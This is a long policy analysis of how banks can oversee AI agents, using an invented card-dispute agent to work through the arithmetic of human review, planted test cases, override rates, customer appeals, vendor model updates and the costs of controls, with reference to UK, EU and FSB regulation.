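Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are out of date as measurements of AI. Their pattern may matter more now, because human involvement did harm where models outperformed people, and models have since overtaken people on many more tasks. But an average score doesn't capture everything a bank wants from a reviewer. A bank might accept a few more small errors to have a reviewer who would stop a $50,000 one.

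*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment at a large European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially on riskier investments, and earned more as a result.

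Yang and colleagues found that customers followed the joint advice of a banker and an AI because a person's presence made it more appealing, not because they thought it was better. The advice in this study was good, so customers gained from trusting it. But they might trust bad advice just as readily if a banker had approved it without reading it, so human approval can increase the harm from an error nobody reviewed.

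### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

Suppose the dispute agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 2% of them are wrong, and bank staff review every decision. The reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They also overturn 3% of the correct decisions, perhaps because a customer's story is moving or a card rule is confusing.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 9,800 |
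| Reviewers overturn | 120 | 294 |
| Reviewers leave alone | 80 | 9,506 |

The reviewers fix 120 errors and create 294, so the bank ends the day with 374 wrong decisions instead of 200, after paying for 500 hours of work. Even if the reviewers caught all 200 original errors, the bank would still have the 294 wrong decisions they created.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of right decisions overturned

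If the agent has a 2% error rate and reviewers catch 60% of errors, review reduces total errors only if reviewers overturn fewer than about 1.2% of right decisions. Careful training might achieve that. Review by the original reviewers would also reduce total errors if the agent's error rate were above about 4.8%. Reviewing everything can therefore make sense when an agent is new and become harmful as it improves, even if the reviewers remain just as careful.

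Human review can also become worthwhile again overnight. On the morning of the tracking fault, 30 of the 50 hourly refusals for undelivered goods were wrong. The same reviewers would have corrected 18 of these and wrongly reversed fewer than one of the 20 correct refusals.

A second reviewer can also change the result. Suppose another reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's verdict, looks at the 414 overturned decisions, and the bank changes a decision only if both reviewers would change it. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer confirms 72 of the 120 good corrections but only about nine of the 294 bad ones. Total errors fall from 200 to 137, for about 4% more work. However, the two will often make the same mistakes, because a confusing rule misleads both. The second review still reduces errors as long as it confirms fewer than 24% of the bad changes.

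Counting errors also treats them all as equal. If correcting an average error does more than 2.45 times as much good as wrongly changing a correct decision does harm, the original review is worthwhile before staff costs. If staff reviewed only the 4,000 claims a day that the agent refuses, of which 100 are refused wrongly, they would give 60 customers the money they were owed. They would also pay $40 each to 117 people who were owed nothing, about $4,700 in total, and the review would take 200 hours. A bank could reasonably decide that this is too expensive for $40 disputes but worthwhile for decisions about closing people's accounts.

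### The dispute over human-in-the-loop

Participants at the Bank of England's 2025 roundtables thought agents challenge the whole concept of a human in the loop. Members of the Bank's consortium expected the concept to become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and move from back-office work to applications that deal with markets. One member thought errors could become so numerous and varied that firms would need to monitor a system's components in real time, not only its outputs.

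Some officials also have doubts about human review. Alexander reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's June draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and made a broader objection, that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the employee who approved its output. Green wanted institutions to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. He wrote about government, but a disputes analyst with 63 seconds per case faces much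 the same problem.

Others think human approval is still necessary for serious decisions. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied how people and automated systems share lending decisions, calls human judgement indispensable in credit, particularly in ambiguous cases. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, notes that regulators increasingly rely on a human in the loop, although researchers know little about how this works in practice. The FSB's final text calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for an agent to ask for approval, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

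Much of this disagreement comes from using one phrase for both approving many small decisions and approving a few large ones. The critics are right that people can't usefully approve 10,000 small decisions a day, but that isn't an argument against having them approve five large ones. Suppose the bank's fraud agent recommends closing five accounts a day. An analyst can spend an hour on each, phone the customer and ask about the suspicious payments. She then has information the agent lacked, which is probably the best reason to expect her to improve the decision. She wouldn't have it if she only reread the agent's file.

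Human approval can be impractical even when the stakes are high. A trading system that waited for a person to approve each order would trade too late, so firms rely on hard limits and a kill switch instead.

Accountability also does not replace review. A senior manager can be fully accountable for the dispute agent without knowing that it is refusing valid claims. Being accountable gives her a reason to pay for ways to find out, but the bank still has to choose which decisions people will review.

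### Choosing what to review

The bank can send its reviewers the cases that the agent is most likely to get wrong, or where a mistake would do the most harm. These might include disputes with an unfamiliar tracking code, claims that took the agent an unusual number of steps to decide, and letters from customers who mention illness or debt.

Suppose this produces 500 cases a day, and they contain 80 of the agent's 200 errors. The same reviewers fix 48 errors and turn about 13 correct decisions into errors, so the total falls from 200 to about 165. The work takes 25 hours of reviewers' time a day instead of 500. The benefit depends on how the bank chooses the cases. If it picked 500 at random, they would contain only ten errors, and the reviewers would fix six and introduce about 15, raising the total to about 209.

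Selective review can miss a kind of mistake that nobody thought to look for, so the bank still needs its random sample, mainly to measure the agent's error rate. A second person should confirm any change to a case from that sample before the bank applies it.

The order in which reviewers see information also affects how much they rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people. Some designs forced participants to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants also liked them least, so a bank that asks its reviewers which screen they prefer may choose a less effective one.

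For the bank, deciding first means the analyst reads the customer's message and the tracking record, chooses "refund" or "refuse", and only then sees the agent's choice. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and the bank can spare the extra time for 500 cases but not for 10,000.

### Planting cases with known answers

A bank can't tell how good its reviewers are from live cases alone, because it doesn't know which of those cases the agent got wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same problem in European law. Under Article 14 of the Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but proving that a decision was biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have been. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias.

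With planted cases, the bank knows the right answers in advance. Airport security has long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The bank could take old disputes that specialists have agreed on, change the names and dates, attach a wrong decision to some of them, and mix them in with live work. Software would have to intercept the reviewer's decisions on these cases so that no real customer gets a letter or a refund.

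An analyst who reviews 140 cases a day might see two planted errors among them, or 100 over ten weeks. If she catches 60 of those, the bank can estimate her true detection rate at 60%, give or take ten percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who needs help, but not to rank colleagues. A team of 20 would see 100 planted errors in two and a half days, so the bank can track the team's average much more closely.

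The bank must also plant correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. These samples need to be larger because wrong overturns are rarer. If the team overturns 15 of 500 correct decisions, its true rate of wrong overturns is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%. That is too high for reviewing everything to reduce errors, which requires a rate below 1.2%.

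Planted errors may also keep people alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers face a similar problem when an agent rarely makes mistakes. But errors are still rare after planting two in 140 cases, and planting many more would leave reviewers too little time for real customers' cases. The bank might get more from showing reviewers every planted error they missed, on the same day.

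This method works best for questions that have an agreed answer, such as whether a parcel arrived. It works less well for questions of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring, where it is unclear whether a firm's overseers must follow the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. Specialists at the bank could similarly disagree about whether a merchant's description of a handbag was misleading. If they can't agree on a case, the bank should not use it to grade anyone.

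### Reading override rates

The FSB suggests tracking how often people override an AI system and looking for patterns. A reviewer who always approves the system's output may not really be checking it. If reviewers override the system constantly, it may be optimizing for the wrong goal. Both patterns deserve investigation, though neither proves that something is wrong.

A reviewer's override rate does not show whether they are overriding the right decisions. The bank's agent is wrong 2% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would override 2% of its decisions, but so would a reviewer who picked 2% of cases at random. Out of 10,000 decisions, the perfect reviewer would correct all 200 errors, while the random one would correct about four and overturn about 196 correct decisions.

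Comparisons between reviewers are more informative if the bank assigns cases at random. If one analyst then overrides 0.1% of decisions and her colleagues override about 4%, differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the gap. Review times also help. An analyst who approves disputes in eight seconds each has not opened the records, but one who takes three minutes may not have read them either.

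If a review team's override rate falls from 4% to 1% over six months, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The bank can test which is more likely by planting errors in the cases they review. If the team caught 60% of planted errors before and still does, the agent has probably improved. If it now catches 20%, the review has become worse, and a bank that tracked only overrides could mistake this for progress.

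The FSB also suggests using overrides to improve the AI system, but the bank should check them first. In the example where staff review everything, 294 of the 414 overrides (71%) are mistakes. An agent trained on all of them would learn mainly from its reviewers' errors. A specialist could check a sample of overrides each week and add only the confirmed ones to the training data.

### When the customer asks for a person

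Appeals are also a form of selective review, in which customers select the cases. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 customers a day and rightly refuses 3,900, and that 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal. The bank gets 225 appeals a day, of which 30, or 13%, are justified. Only 2.5% of all refusals are wrong, so reviewers find errors much more often among appeals than they would in a random sample of refusals. But the other 70 wrongly refused customers never appeal, and people who are ill, busy or not fluent in the bank's language are probably overrepresented among them.

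A bank's letter refusing a refund has to explain, in plain words, how to reach a person and what evidence would help. That person should see the raw records and should not be the one who approved the refusal. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should look for the same fault in other cases. If one customer shows that "label printed" did not mean "delivered", the bank can refund everyone else it refused on those grounds, whether or not they complained.

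In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

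Firms have an incentive to add a person for appearances when rules apply only to "solely" automated decisions. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities reject a "token gesture" and require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had used automated fraud signals to deactivate drivers' accounts. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

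Britain relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can make significant automated decisions more freely, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a British bank also can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve decisions without properly reviewing them. American federal law has no general equivalent.

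A firm might also claim that its software only advises and that someone else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline. It argued that it merely provided information and that the bank had made the decision.

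The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the customer's legal protection, because the agency would have no obligation to her if it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The ruling also makes it harder for a lender to claim that a refusal was a human decision because a clerk signed it. If the clerk almost always follows the score, the decision still counts as automated. A proper review requires someone who can question the score itself, and a bank that buys its scores from another company may have no one able to do that.

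## Keeping control of AI bought from vendors

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported by the 196 firms that the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share was 53% among the systems that could do the most harm, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators caution against comparing years directly because the survey's respondents and scope changed, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) notes. About 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI they built themselves, but only 24% said so of the AI they bought.

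### What a firm gives up when it rents

The invented bank rents the language model in its dispute agent from a vendor. The bank sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. It can't examine the model's internals or check the training data to see whether the model learned card rules from an outdated handbook. The vendor can also change or withdraw the model.

A supplier can also add AI to software the bank already uses. If case-management software starts to summarise customers' messages, analysts may read the summaries instead of the messages, even though no validator has tested the feature. The supplier may rent the model from a developer that has no contract with the bank. The FSB describes large banks that treat AI embedded in a wider product as a separate category of purchase with its own checks.

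CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines MAS issued in October hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, which discusses the earlier draft, adds that using open-source models does not reduce this accountability. The FSB's twelfth practice also leaves firms to manage the risks of AI they buy.

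For the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and its partners surveyed regulators, financial firms and AI vendors. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the financial firm (38%), but only 18% of industry respondents and 16% of vendors agreed. Both groups preferred to decide case by case. Deciding case by case may be fair in a billing dispute between two companies, but a customer whose bank has refused a refund needs to know in advance whom to hold responsible.

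### What the bank settles before signing

The bank's buyers start with due-diligence questions. They can find some of the answers in a model card, where the developer describes a model's data, intended uses and known errors. The FSB points out that these cards are generally not written for finance. A card may describe how the vendor built a model but not how to connect it safely to a refund service.

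The bank therefore asks its own questions, such as whether the vendor trains on customers' messages and which other companies it depends on. The FSB suggests asking how a vendor has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. Questions with checkable answers are the most useful. The bank learns more by asking how many versions the vendor has withdrawn in the past two years, and with how many days' notice, than by asking whether it has a policy on managing changes, because nearly every vendor will say yes to that.

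Rights to information and audit also give a firm some control over a vendor's AI. An auditor can confirm that the vendor tests new versions and restricts who can read customers' messages, but she can't establish why the model refused a particular claim. A vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has passed an outside audit of its governance, but the firm still learns little from this about how well the vendor's model decides card disputes.

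If the vendor won't answer, the FSB suggests compensating controls, including more testing before launch, starting with low-risk uses, and closer human oversight. The bank can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, which might repay it for wrong refunds but would not help it notice them. If no combination of controls is good enough, the FSB accepts that a firm may decide not to use the product.

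### A new version arrives

On 1 March the vendor announces a new version of the model and says it will retire the current one on 30 April. The bank gets 60 days' notice because its contract requires it. A bank that gets the model through a software supplier would depend on that supplier to pass on the notice, and might hear about the change much later.

The bank has pinned its version, which means its requests name one dated release rather than the latest. Without the pin, the agent could have switched to the new model overnight. Even so, the vendor may still change the filters that screen messages or the software that runs the model, so the bank keeps running its nightly test. A pinned version may also lack fixes for known faults.

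The bank then runs 1,000 randomly chosen old disputes, with agreed answers, through both versions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 970 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 6 |

The old version gets 20 cases wrong and the new one 16. The vendor could truthfully advertise this as a 20% reduction in errors, but it is weak evidence of an improvement. The versions differ in 24 cases, of which the new version gets 14 right and the old version 10. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. The bank also runs the old version twice to see how many answers change without any update.

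Eight of the ten new mistakes concern cancelled subscriptions, which make up only 50 of the 1,000 cases. If the pattern holds, the new version will wrongly decide about 80 of the 500 daily subscription disputes. A bank that compared only the overall error rates would have missed this and approved the update.

These tests take two weeks. Staff spend a third week rewriting the agent's instructions on subscriptions and testing again. The bank then lets the new version decide 5% of live disputes for 30 days, so that complaints have time to arrive. The process takes 51 days in total, and 30 days' notice would have left only nine days for the live trial. A bank should therefore work out how long its testing takes before it agrees to a notice period.

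In May, after the full switch, the vendor discovers that the new version sometimes confuses the day and the month in dates. Whether the bank hears about this depends on how the contract defines an incident. If the definition covers only outages and data breaches, the vendor has no duty to report a model that runs normally but makes mistakes. The bank should also ask for prompt notice of known quality faults, so that it can search its traces for affected disputes. Supplier failures are common in other technology too. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual figures under the European Union's resilience law, which are for computer systems in general, not just AI.

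The last tool is an exit plan, in case the vendor fails, raises its prices or offers only versions the bank can't accept. The FSB suggests lining up another provider or being able to do the work manually. The bank keeps its own copies of the instructions, test cases and traces so that switching is realistic. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the bank also runs the 1,000 disputes through a rival's model every few months. If that model gets 30 wrong, switching would mean roughly 300 wrong decisions a day until the bank adapted the instructions.

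### How few suppliers there are, and how much they disclose

An exit plan needs a replacement for the vendor's model. Garvey and colleagues found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These are not market shares, because many firms use more than one vendor. Even those firms may not have a replacement ready, since a bank could use one vendor for disputes and another for writing software without having tested either on the other's job.

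Cloud computing is more concentrated. The three largest providers serve more than 80% of the industry respondents in the Cambridge survey, and DIGIT reports that the top three account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships in the British survey. In that survey's 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the top three accounted for 73% of cloud providers and 44% of model providers. Developers often run their models on the big clouds, so a bank that changes its model vendor may still depend on the same data centres.

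Developers vary widely in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 for the information they publish about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. A company can evidently disclose a great deal about its models and still sell them, although IBM may have less to lose from copying than developers of the most advanced models.

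### What European and British law add

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some contract terms that banks might fail to negotiate themselves. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and each supplier must agree to help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price set in advance. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, rights of access and audit, and a transition period when the contract ends. No EU bank can lawfully buy such a service from a vendor that refuses these terms, which helps small banks most. If a bank doesn't class card disputes as a critical or important function, only the basic terms apply.

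DORA also allows the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisory bodies, to oversee critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for withholding information but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier, which would be very hard on a bank without an exit plan. Some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have.

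None of the 19 is mainly an AI developer, but that may change. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated they expect specialist AI developers to come under direct oversight, according to *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) and *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026).

Britain's critical third parties regime is similar, except that the Treasury chooses the companies. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. Regulators can gather information from these companies and make and enforce rules for them. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, the companies must communicate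 promptly with regulators and customers, particularly in major incidents. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April that an AI provider could qualify for designation if its failure would threaten financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). None of the nine companies designated by November is a specialist AI developer. Google develops its own models, but its designation covers only its cloud business, and only the services that the financial system depends on.

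Neither regime would have done much about the March update. Both concentrate on keeping services running, and the new version responded promptly all day. The subscription fault would have harmed 80 customers a day at one bank, far too few to threaten financial stability.

### Secrecy and bargaining power

Vendors disclose less than banks want mainly because attackers could use details of a model's safeguards to get past them, and competitors could copy its training methods. The FSB accepts that vendors need to keep some information confidential. Banks reply that they can't manage models they can't examine. In the British survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI, and 54% had difficulty applying model risk management to vendors' models.

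The vendors' case for secrecy is strongest for the model's parameters and the design of its security filters. But in March the bank needed only the date of the change, a list of known faults and enough time to test, all of which a vendor could provide without revealing a trade secret. The case for keeping training data secret falls somewhere in between. A lender may have good reason to ask which groups of borrowers the data left out, but a summary might be enough.

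Small firms often can't get even the information that vendors could safely share. Garvey and colleagues found that 53% of industry respondents spend less than $100,000 a year on AI. A firm that spends so little will usually have to accept a large developer's standard contract, whatever it requests during due diligence. This probably helps explain why 81% of British respondents said they relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for AI they didn't know well.

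### Sharing the work of checking

The FSB suggests pooled audits, in which several firms share an auditor to check a vendor, and model cards designed for finance. Breeden's letter describes a British industry group's shared responsibility model, which sets out which security risks the AI provider manages and which the bank manages. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the trade body techUK that features Google Cloud and Microsoft, calls for greater transparency from technology providers, so vendors may be willing to disclose more.

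A shared audit saves everyone from asking the same 200 questions, but it can't show how a model handles one bank's subscription disputes. Small banks could also pool their test cases. If ten banks each contributed 100 old disputes, with customers' details removed, they would have the 1,000 cases that the invented bank used, and they wouldn't need the vendor's permission. They would have to keep the cases private, because a model trained on the answers would pass the test without being any better at the job.

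Direct supervision of vendors is more useful for problems that no single bank can see, such as how many banks would lose their dispute agents on the same day. It also gives a regulator access that a small customer could not negotiate. But banks may check less because they assume the regulator has already checked. British regulators have tried to prevent this by repeating that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

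### Running an open-weight model in-house

A bank can avoid much of its dependence on a vendor by running an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for download, on its own computers. The developer cannot then change or withdraw the bank's copy. If a customer complains five years later, the bank can rerun the case on the same version. Customers' messages also stay on the bank's own systems.

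A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model gains more control over the model than insight into it. The developer may not have published the training data, and the bank still can't tell from the parameters why the model produces a given output. The FSB notes that "open source" can mean anything from a fully open model to one with a restrictive licence, so the bank has to check what it may do with its copy. Attackers can download the same model and privately test thousands of fraudulent claims on it until they find wording that works. The bank also has to find and correct faults that a vendor might have handled, and the best open-weight model may be less capable than the best rented one.

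Cost is the other obstacle. Suppose the invented bank pays a vendor three cents per dispute, or about $110,000 a year. Running its own model might take two servers at $100,000 a year each and three engineers at $150,000 each, which comes to $650,000, or about 18 cents per dispute. A large bank could easily decide that control over versions is worth the extra 15 cents, especially if other departments share the servers. A small bank with 100 disputes a day would pay nearly $18 for each one, almost half the average refund. Small banks are therefore the least able to replace their vendors, even though they also have the least power over them.

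A small bank can instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company and pay by use. It still depends on a supplier, but if that supplier drops the version, the bank can run the same model with another. techUK argues, in a separate report that Wraight describes, that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. For a small bank, a model that several companies can host is probably the cheapest way to get some control and choice, provided the bank has tested the switch in advance.

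## Whether these controls speed up or slow down adoption

A bank pays to test a second model in advance, keep clerks on standby and plant errors in its reviewers' work before these controls prevent any losses, which could slow its use of AI. Many supervisors, advisers and vendors argue instead that firms will adopt AI faster and more widely if they can monitor, limit and stop it.

Whether these controls speed up or slow down adoption depends partly on what counts as adoption. Controls might delay a bank's first AI agent by six months and still leave it with more agents doing useful work three years later. Surveys mostly count the firms that use any AI at all, which is a poor measure of both the delay and the number of useful agents.

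### How controls could speed up adoption

The simplest argument that these controls speed up adoption is that they limit losses. A committee that expects a faulty agent to run for a day will turn down projects that it would approve if it expected the agent to stop within minutes.

Sorting uses by risk can also shorten the queue for approval. Suppose the invented bank's departments propose 60 AI uses a year, and its validators can complete 20 full reviews. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.) If every proposal gets a full review, 40 are still waiting at the end of the first year and 80 at the end of the second. If 45 of the 60 are low-risk, such as summaries of internal meetings, their own departments can check them against a short list. That leaves 15 full reviews, which the validators can finish within the year. But the bank has to sort the proposals correctly, and managers who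 want quick approval have an incentive to call their projects low-risk.

The bank can reuse many controls. The dispute agent needed a store for traces, an identity system and a tested off switch, and an agent that replaces lost cards can use the same ones.

Records from one stage can make the next approval quicker. A validator who has three months of traces and review results for small refunds has less to find out before she approves larger ones. An FCA review of advanced AI in cyber defence, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow (2026), found that some firms start with targeted uses to test whether they are ready for more. Good evidence can also slow adoption for good reason, as when the FSB's international bank rightly postponed its trading model because the tests were disappointing.

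The last argument is that controls build trust. Staff may stop redoing an agent's work in private once they know that someone catches its mistakes, and customers may be more willing to use it. But the savings bank experiment suggests that a person's mere presence can build trust, so a firm might win it even with controls that do little.

### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

British supervisors often argue that controls support adoption. The FCA's *FS25/5* describes the goal of its live testing scheme as "to give firms the confidence to deploy AI systems" in ways that help growth and consumers. Breeden and Woods (2026), both deputy governors of the Bank of England, told three ministers in April that they want responsible adoption to "thrive". They were answering a request for a plan to enable safe AI innovation and for annual reports on how their regulation had helped innovation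 and growth. Having to report on growth every year may give supervisors a reason to favour the view that safety and growth go together.

Advisers and vendors have a more obvious interest, because they would earn more if firms bought more help with controls. Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quotes a director at the consultancy Broadstone, who expects firms that balance AI's uses and risks to build the confidence "needed to drive wider adoption". A lawyer at TLT says the priority is to build in accountability from the start, not to slow adoption. Advai (2025), which sells AI testing and is the FCA's technical partner for live testing, praises the scheme as a way to make services faster and more reliable.

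The lawyer's point about adding controls later is still a good one. If the bank doesn't save the tracking service's raw responses during the agent's first year, it can't recover them in the second.

Banks have mixed interests in these controls. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants said SS1/23, the British guidance on model risk, was a pragmatic way to enable responsible adoption. Firms that praise flexible principles make detailed rules less likely. Large banks may also mind expensive controls less than small rivals do, because they can spread the cost over more customers.

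### One agent with and without controls

Suppose the dispute agent is worth £1 million a year to the bank, and a fault costs £20,000 an hour in wrong payouts, compensation and extra work. Good monitoring and a tested off switch cost £300,000 a year. They cut the time the bank takes to stop a fault from 24 hours to 15 minutes, which reduces the cost of the fault from £480,000 to £5,000.

| How often faults occur | Yearly result without controls | Yearly result with controls |
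|---|---|---|
| Three a year | £1,000,000 − £1,440,000 = −£440,000 | £1,000,000 − £300,000 − £15,000 = £685,000 |
| One in ten years | £1,000,000 − £48,000 = £952,000 | £1,000,000 − £300,000 − £500 = £699,500 |

With three faults a year, the controls turn a loss of £440,000 into a gain of £685,000. With one fault in ten years, they cut the gain from £952,000 to about £700,000. Stopping a fault early saves the bank £475,000, so the controls pay for themselves if faults occur more often than about once every 19 months.

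A control can pay for itself without speeding up adoption. At one fault a year, the bank earns £520,000 without controls and £695,000 with them. It should buy them, but it would launch the agent either way. The controls change that decision only above about two faults a year, when the bank should reject the project without them but approve it with them.

Nobody knows the fault rate before launch, and a short trial doesn't reveal it. An agent that averages three faults a year has a 47% chance of having none in a three-month trial. A bank with poor monitoring may also miss most faults and conclude that it doesn't need better monitoring.

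The answer changes again if a fault goes unnoticed for more than a day. A fault that lasted a week would cost £3.36 million. Even if this happened only once in ten years, the bank would be slightly better off with the controls, at £699,500 a year compared with £664,000 without them.

Controls also vary in cost and benefit, so it is a mistake to treat them as a single purchase. Suppose a basic alert and an off switch cost £50,000 a year and stop a fault after two hours. The bank then earns £830,000 with three faults a year, more than with the full package. With one fault in ten years it earns £946,000, almost as much as with no controls. Cutting the time from two hours to 15 minutes costs another £250,000 a year and saves £35,000 per fault, so it is worthwhile only above about seven faults a year. People might disagree much less about whether controls help or hinder adoption if they specified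 which controls they meant.

The example so far assumes that the bank bears the whole cost of its mistakes, but when the agent wrongly refuses claims, customers bear most of it. If the bank bears only a tenth, three day-long faults cost it £144,000 a year, and it would lose money by spending £300,000 to prevent them. Customers would lose nearly £1.3 million. This bank would adopt AI more cheaply without controls, so someone has to require them. In such cases, customers' losses are a much stronger reason for controls than the claim that controls are good for adoption.

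Each month that the agent waits for approval also costs the bank about £83,000 in lost benefits. A six-month wait costs £500,000, slightly more than a single fault that lasts a day.

Smaller projects depend on sharing the cost of controls. A bank might have five possible AI agents, each worth £200,000 a year. If each needs its own controls at £300,000 a year, the bank should launch none of them. If the agents share a common set of controls costing £250,000 a year, and each adds £50,000, the five together bring in £1 million a year and their controls cost £500,000. The first agent alone would lose £100,000 a year, so no department will want to go first, and somebody senior has to pay for the shared controls.

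### What firms say holds them back

According to the Bank of England's summary of its 2025 roundtables, participants said that second-line risk staff are wary of AI, which may delay launches. They disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable or avoidable. Possible causes were a shortage of people who understand the technology and the wish to be able to show, comprehensively, that the firm meets supervisors' expectations.

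Better records should help firms prove compliance. They do little to ease the shortage of experts and may make it worse, because experts have to design each test and interpret its results.

Roundtable participants also said that vendors' uneven knowledge of banking rules slows contract negotiations. Some expected minimum standards to emerge by themselves, but saw a disadvantage in waiting. Several blamed delays on the data protection impact assessments that the law sometimes requires before a firm uses personal data in a new way. International firms said that differences between British, American and European rules raised their costs and stopped them from using the same system everywhere. Insurers had a more basic problem, since many hear from a customer only at renewal or after an accident and so have little data.

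But participants supported the PRA's framework, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Breeden and Woods recall that when the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 how their rules applied to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. The delays therefore seem to come more from how firms apply the rules than from the rules themselves.

That evidence is limited. The Bank's summary is anonymous and doesn't count how many people held each view. The host also supervised the participants, and observers from the FCA and the Treasury were in the room, so someone who thought the whole framework was a mistake may have kept quiet.

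Uncertainty about what rules require also slows adoption. According to the Latham & Watkins briefing carried by LawFuel, firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey et al., 2026), 69% of industry respondents ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority. A manager who doesn't know what is enough to comply may do far too much or put the project off. This is probably the best argument that guidance helps adoption, though it supports clear guidance more than strict guidance.

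### What the adoption surveys can show

The Cambridge survey covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including 203 fintechs (young, technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions. Of the financial firms surveyed, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage, but only 14% saw it as transforming their strategy.

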